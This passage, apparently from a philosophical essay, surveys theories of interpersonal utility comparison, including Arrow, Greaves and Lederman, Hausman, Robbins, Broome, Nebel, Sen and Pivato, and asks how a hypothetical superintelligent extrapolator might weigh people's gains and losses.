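3. Only the order of the positions matters, so we can stretch or squeeze everyone's scale in the same way without changing the result.
4. An option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is better.
5. People who are indifferent among all the options don't affect the result.

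Only leximin and leximax meet all five. The reason is easiest to see when a woman and a man disagree about two options and she is worse off than he is under both. From worst to best, the four positions are hers under the option she likes less, hers under the option she prefers, his under the option he likes less, and his under the option he prefers. By stretching the common scale, we can turn any such case into any other. A rule unaffected by stretching must therefore treat them all alike, so either the worse-off person always gets their way or the better-off person always does. To eliminate leximax, we need only add the condition that, in at least one case, someone who is better off than everybody else and disagrees with all of them doesn't get his way.

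### Why the ranking cannot support a sum

The same stretching explains why we can't use Dora's ranking to add up gains and losses. Both sets of numbers below put P and L in the order she gave.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ann under P | 1 | 1 |
| Ben under L | 2 | 98 |
| Ann under L | 3 | 99 |
| Ben under P | 100 | 100 |
| Ann's gain from moving to L | 2 | 98 |
| Ben's loss from moving to L | 98 | 2 |
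| Larger sum | P | L |

Ben loses 49 times as much as Ann gains on the first set, while on the second she gains 49 times as much as he loses. An extrapolator given only the order would have no basis for choosing between the two sets. It also couldn't weigh a few people's strong wishes against many people's weak ones, which Yudkowsky wanted it to do.

Someone who accepts Arrow's ranking and also thinks that vNM utilities measure how much a person gains must also accept comparisons of gains between people, because a ranking of many finely graded situations would probably contain the two exact level matches that fix an exchange rate between two people's utilities. Arrow could accept the ranking without comparing gains only because he denied that choices between gambles measure them.

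Arrow was not satisfied with leximin. His first reservation was that nothing in the ranking favours the badly off. The condition that rules out leximax, the rule that always favours the best-off, has to come from outside the ranking, and one could just as well add the opposite condition. People often justify priority for the badly off on the grounds that they gain more from each extra dollar, which is a claim about the size of gains that the ranking cannot support.

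His other reservation concerned small losses. Suppose a change makes the worst-off person very slightly worse off and everyone else much better off. Leximin rejects the change, however small the loss. Arrow thought it reasonable to accept the change if the loss was small enough, but no rule can meet that condition along with all the others. He also had in mind the practical case of saving for future generations. We expect them to be better off than we are, so under a rule that puts the worst-off first, we should not save for them, yet most people think that productive investments are worth some sacrifice. Arrow concluded that ordinal comparisons are not enough to account for our intuitions about justice. That seems right, so even a complete and correct ranking from Dora would be too little for many of the decisions an extrapolator would have to make.

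### When spectators disagree

So far, Dora has been the only spectator. Adler describes the ranking behind Harsanyi's comparisons as "supposedly common" to all spectators, and Arrow's construction depends just as much on agreement. Ann, Ben and anyone else making the comparison must reach the same result.

Suppose it doesn't, and that Dora, Ed and Fay rank the lives of an academic, a financial adviser and a monk as follows.

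| Spectator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Academic | Adviser | Monk |
| Ed | Adviser | Monk | Academic |
| Fay | Monk | Academic | Adviser |

By two votes to one, the academic is better off than the adviser, the adviser better off than the monk, and the monk better off than the academic, so a majority vote doesn't give us a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that the alternatives in the theorem can be just about anything, so they can be lives. The impossibility that extended sympathy was supposed to avoid therefore returns when we combine the spectators' rankings. If we impose Arrow's conditions on how we combine them, one spectator becomes a dictator whose ranking decides who is better off than whom.

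Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, think that some of Arrow's conditions are too strong here. Policymakers need a complete ranking, because they have to choose something. But there may be no fact about which of two lives is better, so a ranking of lives can have gaps. It also doesn't have to cover irrational preferences. Greaves and Lederman relax both conditions and find that the problem remains in a different form. They still assume, among other things, that:

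- if every spectator ranks one life above another, the first is better;
- if one life is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third;
- to compare two lives, we need to know only how the spectators rank those two;
- the rule treats spectators equally, although Ann's opinion may count for more on lives that she herself might lead, provided that Ben has the same privilege;
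- the spectators could rank a large range of lives in many different ways.

Their "Spinelessness Theorem" shows that under these assumptions every spectator has a veto within that range. If Fay alone ranks the monk above the academic, then the academic is not better off than the monk. With millions of spectators, hardly any comparisons would be left. If even one rational, well-informed person considered education a bane, we could not say that an educated life is better than an otherwise equally good uneducated one. Yet Greaves and Lederman take it as obvious that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave.

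Including gambles doesn't help as long as we keep the condition that only two lives at a time matter. We would know each spectator's vNM utilities for the possible lives, but Dora's units would not be comparable with Ed's. Weighing their opinions by how strongly they hold them would require interpersonal comparisons between spectators, and we were asking the spectators in order to get such comparisons.

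Greaves and Lederman recommend dropping that condition and letting the comparison of two lives depend on how spectators rank other lives too. They suggest starting from the Kemeny–Young rule, which selects the ranking that differs from the spectators' rankings on the fewest pairs in total. For Dora, Ed and Fay, the rule produces a tie, because each of their rankings differs from the other two on four pairs in total, and every other ranking differs from all three on five. A fourth spectator who agreed with Dora would break the tie in favour of her ranking.

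The rule escapes the theorem, but its answers would be odd facts about well-being. A change in a fourth person's tastes could change whether the academic is better off than the monk, even if nothing in either life had changed. Greaves and Lederman don't endorse the rule in this form, which ignores gambles, and they reject the whole approach for other reasons. An extrapolator could easily calculate the rule's result, but somebody would have to decide to use this rule.

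### Whether extrapolation would bring agreement

Such a rule would be unnecessary if spectators agreed, but Arrow gave one reason to expect disagreement. If your satisfaction depends on some inner quality that I lack, I have never had the experience I would need to judge it. I can only estimate how satisfied you are, and my estimate will probably differ from yours. An extrapolator could do much better, because it could tell a spectator what a monk's days are like for the monk, or perhaps work out how the spectator would judge them after living that way for years.

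But people can disagree even when neither is ignorant. Broome's academic and his financial adviser may know everything about each other's lives and still each prefer their own. On some theories, the moral facts are constituted by the preferences of idealized judges, called "ideal advisors". *Aggregating moral preferences* (Adler 2016) asks whether we have reason to believe that these advisors could still rank the alternatives differently. Greaves and Lederman think that spectators could. If rationality only requires a ranking to be consistent, then turning any rational ranking of lives upside down gives another rational ranking, and more information and better logic don't force anyone to adopt one over the other.

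A more demanding idea of rationality would exclude some rankings. It might imply, for instance, that nobody could rationally want to spend a lifetime counting blades of grass. But as Greaves and Lederman observe, we could justify such a requirement only by assuming that some lives are better than others. We would then be relying mostly on a theory of which lives are good, and little on the spectators' preferences. A machine might discover that such a theory is true, but it would need moral philosophy to do so, because modelling more brains would not be enough.

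Human beings may also be similar enough that informed spectators would agree without any such requirement. This is an empirical question that an extrapolator could investigate. It seems quite likely to me that the spectators would agree in substance about Queen Victoria and the slave, but much less likely that they would agree about an academic and a monk.

 

How the spectators came to agree would also matter. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include people growing up together, who may agree because the most persuasive of them won over the others. Their agreement would be better evidence of a fact about well-being if they reached the same ranking from different starting points, regardless of the order in which they learned things and whom they talked to. Even then, agreement on a ranking would support leximin and the grading principle, but we could not infer from it how much Ann gains.

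### A person as a list of qualities

Arrow ended his 1978 paper with a doubt about extended sympathy as a whole. He had quoted a passage in which Pascal asks whether someone who loves a woman for her beauty really loves her. Pascal answers no, because smallpox could destroy her beauty without killing her, and the man would then stop loving her. The same is true of loving her for her judgment or memory, since she could lose either and still be herself. Pascal concludes that we never love a person, only qualities.

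Arrow's complete list of goods treats people in much the same way, and he felt that this denied their individuality in some deep sense. The possibility of comparing people seemed to him to deny their autonomy and something in each person that can't be measured against anyone else, though he admitted that he couldn't put the thought well and wasn't sure he would defend it. He suspected that this feeling was why he had been so reluctant to give up pure ordinalism, even though he wanted a basis for a theory of justice.

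One can reply that comparing two people in one respect doesn't reduce either of them to that respect. Greaves and Lederman describe a man called Donald who gives $5 to buy a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, because he firmly believes that the child can expect to gain far more than he loses. Donald compares his loss with the child's gain without treating the child as a bundle of qualities or as interchangeable with anyone else. The comparison also doesn't settle what others may do to either of them, since someone can accept it and still think it wrong to take Donald's $5 without his consent.

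Arrow's doubt is a stronger objection to his own defence of extended sympathy, in which a person's identity no longer matters once the list of qualities is complete. But the results about leximin don't depend on that defence. They need only a ranking of pairs such as Ann under L and Ben under P, and Arrow acknowledged that there were other ways to defend such a ranking. Dora might arrive at hers by caring about Ann and Ben as particular people and asking which of them is worse off.

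## The position that comparisons are chosen, not found

Dora can care about Ann and Ben and ask which is worse off without settling what kind of question that is. A hedonic realist would treat it as a question about what Ann and Ben feel. Others treat it as a question about how much each should count, or which scale to adopt, so no study of their minds could answer it. Writers who take the second view tend to conflate the claim that no fact about preferences links Ann's gains to Ben's with the claim that anyone who compares people's gains is making a moral judgment or following a convention. The first claim could be true and the second false, because comparisons might still be facts about something other than preferences, such as pain.

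### Hausman's case against preference theories

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman didn't go quite as far as the first claim. He thought that preferences do allow one way of comparing gains between people, provided that everybody's utility scale has a top and a bottom, but that this way gives unacceptable verdicts. His target was the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it, whether or not they feel any satisfaction. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical reply that borrows his title, reduces the argument to three premises:

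1. The only way to compare preference satisfaction between people is the 0-to-1 rule, which puts the top of everybody's utility scale at 1 and the bottom at 0.
2. The 0-to-1 rule is unfair.
3. A conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

It follows that well-being is not preference satisfaction. Hausman kept interpersonal comparisons, which he thought people couldn't do without, and gave up the theory.

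Hausman spent most of his effort on the first premise. Economists say that utility merely represents preference, and he took them literally. On that reading, Ann's utility number records only where an outcome comes in her ranking, not an amount of something she has, like blood. To compare her with Ben, we therefore have to compare where outcomes come in their two rankings.

If we know only the order of people's preferences, we can identify the top, the bottom and a large undifferentiated middle. Counting the options below each person's place doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we divide the options. A week by the sea could count as one option, or as a different one for each beach. And once we include gambles, every place in the middle has infinitely many options above and below it.

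He also didn't think extended sympathy could fill the gap. If someone prefers being Ann under L to being Ben under P, we can ask who this someone is and why their preference matters. A bystander may prefer Ann's position because she admires Ann, which has no bearing on whether Ann is better off. If she prefers it because she already believes Ann is better off, we can't use her preference to support that belief.

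Ann's and Ben's choices between gambles give the distances within each ranking a size. If a scale has no top or bottom, the distance above and below every place on it is still infinite. If it has both, we can say what fraction of the way up a person is, and Hausman argued that this fraction is the only thing left to compare. He gave two reasons for treating everybody's bottom as equal:

- At the bottom of their scales, Ann and Ben have no preference satisfaction at all. To insist that Ben's bottom is lower, we would have to bring in another quantity, such as misery.
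- Suppose that Ben is at his bottom and his preferences gradually become identical to Ann's, while he stays at the bottom and is no better or worse off than before. He must now be exactly as well off as Ann would be at hers. Since the change made him neither better nor worse off, he must have been level with her all along.

Neither reason appeals to fairness, as earlier defenses of the rule usually did. (Freeman's range from 0 to 1023 resembles the rule, but it was a way of storing numbers.) Hausman's scale also covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options available on some occasion. Discovering that an option is impossible therefore doesn't move the ends of the scale, although it did change Mennen's standard deviations.

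### A paradise that Ben had never imagined

But conceiving of something new does move them. Suppose the outcomes Ann has thought of range in utility from 0 to 10, and Ben's from 0 to 4. If the outcome changes from P to L, Ann gains 2 and Ben loses 1. Under the 0-to-1 rule, these become a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.25, so P is better.

Ben then reads a novel about a paradise he had never imagined, which would have a utility of 10 for him. His loss shrinks to 0.1, and L is now better. His position under L also falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although his feelings about P and L have not changed. The rule disadvantages people who are good at imagining bliss and favors people who are good at imagining horrors.

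Critics of the rule, including Sen, Rawls and Hammond, had offered other cases in which it has implausible results. Hausman shared their intuitions but concluded that if the rule follows from taking preference theories literally, these results are reasons to reject the theories.

An extrapolator could remove differences in imagination by telling everyone about every possibility. Hausman thought his conclusion still held for such well-informed preferences, though less obviously. The comparison would then depend on how people felt about the most extreme possibilities. If a fully informed Ben cared enormously about some cosmic paradise and Ann did not, his everyday wishes would take up a tiny part of his scale, just as Alice's wish to stay alive took up little of hers because she was obsessed with the cookie. If Ben's utilities had no upper limit, the rule would give no answer.

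### Whether desires have a strength of their own

Weintraub thinks Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail. She adds that the third premise, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

Greaves and Lederman point out that a desire theory of well-being can't just count satisfied desires, because a strong desire for a good job should count for more than a weak desire for something else. Hausman's scale can accommodate that difference within one life. But perhaps a desire also has a strength that doesn't depend on what else the person wants, which would be a reason to resist the first premise. Ann may long for L so much that it keeps her awake, and she may learn quickly from anything that brings it closer. Ben may want P mildly and everything else mildly too, so he chooses as decisively as she does and their choices don't reveal the difference.

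If desires have strengths of this kind, Hausman's two arguments that everyone is equally badly off at the bottom of their scale fail. At the bottom, someone who wanted everything mildly has lost less than someone who wanted everything intensely. And when Ben's preferences become identical to Ann's, his desires may also grow stronger, and then he doesn't stay as well off as he was.

Hausman could reply that this strength of desire is a state of mind, and that anyone who relies on it has stopped treating utility as a mere index of preference. That is correct, but it helps the extrapolator, because a machine could look for strength of desire in a brain but not for a place in a ranking. One candidate is the signals that drive reward learning, on which Vlaovic based his account, though the machine would still need a linking principle for them.

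List sees two ways to choose between exchange rates that fit all the evidence. We can posit a linking principle, which is a fixed connection between utility and something observable, or we can give moral significance to certain states of affairs. Neither step is purely empirical, though he thinks neither has to be arbitrary. Robbins's examples are of the second, moral kind.

### Robbins and the Brahmin

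In 1932, Robbins denied that comparisons between people had any scientific standing. Levy and Peart (2016) note in *The Inscrutability of the Mind* that he thought economists were interested in them only because many early economists had been utilitarians.

The practical issue was taxation. The economist A. C. Pigou had argued that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor raises total welfare, because an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have. Robbins accepted that an economist could verify this decline in value for a single person. But concluding that a transfer between two people raises total welfare requires a further assumption about how sensitive each is to money. Suppose that doubling anyone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar to them. A man with a hundred times Ben's wealth gets a hundredth as much from the dollar as Ben does if they are equally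 sensitive, but ten times as much if he is a thousand times as sensitive.

Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprint of a comment from 1938, explained how he had come to his view by recalling a story about an official in India who tried to explain Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that they couldn't possibly be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as a nearby untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but he couldn't see how to prove him wrong by the methods that settle other disagreements about society.

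He didn't conclude that people should stop making comparisons. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* collects passages in which he calls his own attitude to politics "provisional utilitarianism" and says that calculations that don't treat people as equal are usually "morally revolting". He only wanted economists to state the assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, which he thought was justified more by ethics than by science. Pigou's tax raises welfare if that assumption holds.

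Robbins's treatment of the Brahmin combines the question of whether the Brahmin is really ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable with the question of whether society should give him more if he is. The Brahmin could be right about the first and wrong about the second, and our disgust at his attitude isn't evidence about what an untouchable feels. If pleasure has a real intensity, "ten times" is a claim about two human brains, and their similarity is a good reason to think it false. Robbins had only introspection and behaviour to go on, while a superintelligence that models minds would have much more evidence. His argument shows that the assumption of equal capacity went beyond the evidence available in 1938, but that doesn't make the assumption a moral principle.

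Rossi (2014), in *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered*, is more hopeful about the evidence. He builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that people understand others by simulating their minds, and argues that such simulation might, under certain conditions, make comparisons scientifically acceptable. The conditions matter a great deal because people simulate others with their own minds. When the Brahmin imagines the untouchable's day, his reactions are on his own scale. To correct for a difference between their scales, he would first need to know how large it was.

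Everyday comparisons can also be understood as choices that make no scientific claim. Levy and Peart mention the economist Philip Wicksteed, who shared Jevons's scepticism but filled his theory with people who compare without difficulty. In Levy and Peart's view, a gift is no more a scientific claim than choosing apples over tangerines is. That fits some gifts, but a father who tries to give the last slice of bread to the hungrier child can be mistaken about which child is hungrier, and simply liking apples carries no similar risk of error.

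### Comparisons as moral judgments

If comparisons are moral judgments, we should be able to say what they are judgments about. Hammond's *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (2012) begins with Robbins's remark that his own comparisons were "more like judgments of value" than judgments of verifiable fact, and offers an account of the values involved. In outline, Hammond counts people's personal characteristics among the consequences of a decision, so an ethical decision-maker can have preferences about what sorts of people there are. Saying that Ann under L is better off than Ben under P then means that adding a person in Ann's position would be ethically better than adding one in Ben's. If it would be twice as good, adding one person in Ann's position would be worth adding two in Ben's.

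Hammond's account makes clear what someone who makes a comparison would be willing to do. But adding a gloomy surgeon to the world might do more good than adding a cheerful gambler, because the surgeon would help patients, and this wouldn't make the surgeon better off than the gambler. To exclude such cases, Hammond's decision-maker would have to consider only how each life goes for the person who leads it. She would then need the comparison of well-being that her preferences were supposed to explain.

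Broome also connects comparisons with ethics. He thinks that judging which benefit counts for more settles which is greater, whereas most people suppose that we first discover which is greater and then conclude that it counts for more. If L is better than P, the choice affects nobody else, and we are treating Ann and Ben impartially, then Ann's gain is greater than Ben's loss. On this view, there is no further fact about the size of the gain for the machine to discover.

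This makes it hard to state the view, which many people find attractive, that the badly off should have priority. Suppose that Ann is much worse off than Ben. Someone who holds this view may want to say that Ann's gain is smaller than Ben's loss but matters more. If mattering more is what makes a gain greater, that claim contradicts itself. They therefore need some other measure of gains, such as an amount of pleasure, and must again ask whether a common scale for it exists.

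A moral judgment may be correct, so Broome's position doesn't imply that comparisons are arbitrary. If L is better than P, people who deny it are mistaken. An extrapolator might even discover that L is better, but it would do so by reasoning well about ethics. A more detailed model of Ann's brain would help only by supplying facts to reason about.

### Adding without comparing

In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022), Jacob Nebel argues that people's utilities can be added without comparing their well-being. On his view, Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums of utilities, on which Mennen relied, neither presupposes such comparisons nor implies them. Philosophers have usually thought that it does one or the other, since a weight of 2 on Ben's utility seems to show how his units compare with Ann's.

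He treats the weights as dimensional constants. A spring constant converts metres of stretch into newtons of force, but this doesn't imply that a metre is larger or smaller than a newton. Similarly, Ben's weight converts units of his good into units of overall good. If we triple all of Ben's numbers and divide his weight by 3, the ranking of options stays the same.

To see how someone could find the weights without comparing gains, let us add a disaster, D, with a utility of 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben. It is the worst outcome for both of them. Suppose that P is exactly as good overall as a gamble with an 80% chance of L and a 20% chance of D. If k is Ben's weight divided by Ann's, then

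1 + 3k = 0.8 × (3 + 2k) + 0.2 × k

so k is about 1.17. One judgment about which prospects are equally good has fixed the ratio, and nobody had to say whether Ann gains more than Ben loses.

Nebel's argument about what the theorem requires is convincing, and it means that an extrapolator could act for both people even if "Ann gains more than Ben" had no meaning. But the theorem starts with an overall ranking of outcomes and gambles. Ann and Ben disagree about P and L, so the extrapolator would have to get that ranking from something other than their preferences.

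### A unit that both people can use

In 1957, the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that there seemed to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to learn how their units of utility relate. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a general way to supply one.

Their simplest example has two goods. Everyone's utility is the amount of the first good plus some function of the amount of the second:

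u = x₁ + v(x₂)

Each person has a different v, so tastes for the second good differ. But one more unit of the first good raises everybody's utility by 1, no matter what they already have. So a utility difference of 5 means the same for Ann as for Ben, and it is the value of five more units of the first good. Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear.

The common unit can be any family of changes to the state of the world, not just amounts of a physical good, as long as the sizes of the changes add up, so that a change of size 2 followed by one of size 3 amounts to one of size 5. Such a family is a common unit for a group if a change of size t raises each member's utility by exactly t, from any starting point where the change is possible. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities interpersonally comparable when the group has a common unit.

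They also prove when a common unit exists. A person's gradient lists how fast their utility rises as each feature of the state increases. Given a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists if and only if, in every state, no weighted sum of people's gradients is zero when the weights, which may be negative, sum to 1. Equivalently, in every state some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate.

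The condition fails if three people divide a fixed sum of money and each cares only about their own share. Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so no change can serve as a common unit. The condition also fails if two people have the same preferences but one has utilities three times as large, because any change would affect the person with larger utilities three times as much.

That second case matters for Mack and Jenny, who make all the same choices although he may enjoy getting what he wants much more than she does. Under this definition, their gains are comparable only if we count them as equal. This result is hard to avoid when starting from preferences alone, as Caradonna and Raines do, and they don't claim to measure what anyone actually feels. They ask when a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as amounts of the same thing. They prove that when a common unit exists,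 a planner who relies only on comparisons of gains, treats people alike and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions must maximize the sum of people's utilities.

### More than one unit

The utilities in that result already have a scale. If we know only people's preferences, there may be several possible common units, and how the sums rank the options can depend on which one we use. Ann and Ben both prefer P to D and L to D, so we can use a shift of probability from D to P or from D to L as the common unit.

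| Unit | Worth to Ann on her old scale | Worth to Ben on his old scale | Ann's gain from P to L, in the new unit | Ben's loss, in the new unit | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P for certain in place of D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | L |
| L for certain in place of D | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | P |

Both units satisfy the definition. We can get any positive exchange rate between Ann and Ben by shifting probability among D, P and L in other proportions, so in this example requiring a common unit doesn't rule out any of these rates.

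It rules out more methods in a large group with varied tastes. When people choose between gambles over money, Caradonna and Raines find that only a few methods remain: weighted sums of vNM utilities, the Nash social welfare function (which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them), and certain mixtures of the two. The 0-to-1 rule is the weighted sum that uses a shift of probability from the lowest prize to the highest as its unit. So the rule Hausman thought preference theories were stuck with is here one option among several. Caradonna and Raines write that selecting a unit requires "additional economic or normative considerations".

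Their tax example shows that this selection can change which tax a planner chooses. One household has twice the income of each of two others, and the planner can raise the same revenue by increasing the price of either of two goods. The common unit is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. In this unit, the households lose a total of 0.65 under the first tax and 0.88 under the second, so the planner chooses the first. If the planner instead measures each household's utility in money at a fixed set of prices, the total losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the planner chooses the second.

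Caradonna and Raines call the sum of money measures incoherent, because no common unit fits all three. Their method has the advantage of avoiding this problem. But its unit counts a 1% increase in consumption equally for every household, so a dollar counts half as much for a household with twice the income. Many people would consider this weighting fair, and others would consider it not egalitarian enough, but it would be odd to call it a discovery about the households.

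### Letting people choose the exchange rate

A superintelligence could leave the choice to the people it models. It would work out which exchange rate between people's gains, or which rule for finding one, each person would endorse after learning the facts and thinking for a long time. If everyone endorsed the same rate, the machine could adopt it. It would have discovered a convention that people would accept, but not necessarily a fact about whose gain is greater.

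If they disagree, the machine has to combine their answers. Suppose Ann and Ben care only about getting their own way. L wins if one of Ben's units is worth less than two of Ann's, so Ann endorses a rate below 2 and Ben a rate above 2. If the machine adopts Ann's rate, her utility is 3 and Ben's is 2. If it adopts Ben's, her utility is 1 and his is 3. These are the numbers we started with, so we need an exchange rate to add up their preferences about exchange rates. We could ask them which rate to use for that, but they would give the same answers for the same reasons, and asking again would lead to the same problem each time.

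Sincere moral opinions may be easier to combine than selfish ones. Suppose that, after reflection, Ann thinks one of Ben's units is worth one of hers, and Ben thinks it is worth three. We can look for a rate that equals the average of their opinions when we use that same rate to weight Ben's opinion relative to Ann's. If we start with equal weights, the average is 2. We then give Ben's opinion twice the weight of Ann's, and the average rises to 2.33. Repeating the step gives 2.4, and the averages settle at about 2.41, which ends the regress and means that P wins.

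Ann and Ben could instead have expressed the same opinions as the value of one of Ann's units in terms of Ben's. Ann's figure would still be 1, and Ben's would be one third. The same procedure would then settle at about 0.58, which makes one of Ben's units worth about 1.73 of Ann's, so L wins. The result depends on whose unit we express in terms of the other's, and asking Ann and Ben to vote on that would restart the regress.

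The designers could stop the regress at the outset by choosing a procedure that doesn't measure the strength of anyone's opinion. They could give each person one vote on the exchange rate, although Ann and Ben would tie, and a larger group's majority preferences might form a cycle, like those of the three spectators who ranked the academic, the adviser and the monk. Or they could draw one person's preferred rate at random, which always produces an answer. Neither procedure requires anyone to compare gains, but giving people equal votes or equal chances is itself a decision about how much each person's opinion counts, and the designers would have to make it before the machine consulted anybody. Yudkowsky's first machine, which was to ask humanity what should replace it, would need such a decision too.

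Such a decision resembles Robbins's assumption of equality but is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on whether people have equal capacities for happiness. One can give the Brahmin and the untouchable a vote each without having any opinion about what either feels.

If Broome is right that there are correct answers about whose benefit counts for more, the machine could also treat people's opinions about the exchange rate as evidence, giving more weight to those who reason better about such things, as we do with opinions about medicine. But it would then need a standard for good moral reasoning, and people who disagree about exchange rates may well disagree about that standard.

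Unanimity avoids these difficulties where it exists, and people who disagree about the right rate may still all reject some rates. Ann's rate is 1 and Ben's is 3, but both would reject a rate of 1,000. If every other informed person rejected it too, the machine could rule it out without weighing one person's opinion against another's. It would need a further decision only when the choice depended on which of the still-disputed rates it used.

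## The position that comparisons are only partly determinate

Partial comparability is the view that only exchange rates within some range are admissible, so only some comparisons between people have answers. For example, we could admit every rate from Ann's 1 to Ben's 3, and no others, instead of choosing between the two.

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, set out to formalize this view. He observed that economists had considered only two extremes. Alfred Marshall had treated different people's welfare as fully comparable and Robbins had treated it as not comparable at all, yet people often make judgments that need only partial comparability. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's rhetorical question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Someone can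 answer no without knowing exactly how Nero's welfare compares with that of any other Roman.

### Adding up with a range of rates

Sen adds up people's utilities at every admissible rate, and calls one option better than another only if its total is higher at every rate. In the move from P to L, Ann gains two of her units and Ben loses one of his. If one of Ben's units is worth k of Ann's, L's total exceeds P's by 2 − k of Ann's units.

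| Admissible values of k | L's total minus P's | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 | L |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | L |
| 1 to 3 | Between −1 and 1 | Unranked |
| 2.5 to 4 | Between −2 and −0.5 | P |
| Any positive number | Anything below 2 | Unranked |

If only one rate for converting one person's gains into another's is admissible, we compare options by converting the gains at that rate and adding them up. If every positive rate is admissible, one option beats another only if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

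Even a fairly wide range of rates can rank some options that unanimity can't. Suppose a third option, R, gives Ann 6 and Ben 2. Ben prefers P to R, so the two don't agree, but R has the larger total at any rate below 5 and is therefore better than P across the whole range from 1 to 3. In Nero's case, the range could be far wider and still give a clear answer. Suppose he gained ten of his units and a million other Romans each lost one of theirs. Even if each of his units were worth a thousand of anyone else's, his gain would come to 10,000 against a loss of 1,000,000.

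Two unranked options are not tied. If P and L were tied, any improvement to L would make it better than P. But raising Ann's utility under L from 3 to 3.1 improves L, and with rates from 1 to 3, L is still unranked against P.

This can lead to a bad series of choices if a machine may choose either of two unranked options. It might move from P to L, and later from L to a slightly worse version of P that gives Ann 0.9 instead of 1. The range from 1 to 3 rules out neither move, but together they leave Ann worse off and Ben no better off. The machine could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has already turned down. It could also leave things as they are whenever it can't rank the alternatives, though that favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement.

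Somebody also has to decide where the range begins and ends. If it runs from 0.5 to 1.9, L is better, and if it runs from 0.5 to 2.1, the options are unranked. The endpoint can therefore matter to Ann and Ben as much as an exact rate would. It matters less in cases like Nero's, where any sensible range gives the same answer.

Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, lets a person's weight vary between decisions, so that someone who feels strongly about a choice, relative to some norm, gets a larger say in it. Friends often decide things this way. But Ann's norm has to be comparable with Ben's, or the one with the lower norm will get too large a say.

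### Where rough comparisons might come from

Sen's method starts from a range of rates, and Pivato's model offers a possible basis for one. Pivato describes a person at a given moment by a "psychophysical state", which combines a physical state, such as health, wealth and location, with a psychological state, such as personality, beliefs, desires and memories. (The psychological state might include the complete structure of the person's brain.) He then supposes that there is an objective ranking of these states, with gaps in it, that meets two conditions:

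- When two states have the same psychology, the ranking agrees with how someone with that psychology ranks the physical conditions.
- For any person in any condition, there is some condition, possibly an extreme one, in which a given other person would be at least as well off, and another in which that person would be no better off.

In Pivato's example, Zara and her family and friends are comfortable, healthy and safe, while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp or dying of hemorrhagic fever. Zara is better off on any account of well-being. If their circumstances were roughly equal, the ranking might not compare them. Pivato thinks rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato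 (2009) adds that even very weak assumptions about comparability can eliminate most of the options that unanimity leaves open.

He believes in such a ranking mainly because people already compare different psychologies within their own lives. A woman who remembers her feelings accurately can tell that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager. Someone deciding whether to start therapy chooses between possible future selves with different personalities. The appeal to memory seems the stronger argument, because a person who chooses between future selves may be applying her present values, as Broome did when he preferred an academic's life to a financial adviser's, without judging which future self would be better off.

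In one of Pivato's examples, the gaps widen as people become less alike. Everyone's scale has the same zero, perhaps the value of permanent unconsciousness, but the size of the units can differ between two people by a factor of up to c^d, where d is the psychological distance between them and c is a constant greater than 1. Suppose c is 2. If Ann and Ben are half a step apart, one of Ben's units is worth between 0.71 and 1.41 of Ann's, so L is better than P. If they are two steps apart, the range is from 0.25 to 4 and the options are unranked. However different their minds are, Zara's life is still better than Juan's if hers is above zero and his is below.

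The example gives no way to measure psychological distance. Someone would have to decide how much a difference in temperament adds to it compared with a difference in memory, and whether either difference affects the size of a person's units.

### A rule that looks safe and isn't

It might seem that we could at least say that one person is better off than another if she scores higher on every item in a good list of measures. Pivato himself mentions this as plausible in Zara's case, but he also explains a result by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu that rules it out as a general principle. Suppose the list has two items, health and friendship. Situation S scores 1 for health and 2 for friendship, and situation T scores 2 and 1. Ann prefers T and Ben prefers S. Let S+ and T+ be versions of S and T that score 0.01 higher on both items, which is too little to change either preference.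 Then:

1. Ben in S is worse off than Ann in S+, because she scores higher on both items.
2. Ann in S+ is worse off than Ann in T, because she prefers T.
3. Ann in T is worse off than Ben in T+, because he scores higher on both items.
4. Ben in T+ is worse off than Ben in S, because he prefers S.

So Ben in S is worse off than himself in S, which is impossible. The list treats equal scores as equal well-being, which leaves almost no room for people to care about different things. Requiring a large lead on every item would probably avoid the contradiction, but we would need to know how large the lead must be to outweigh differences in taste.

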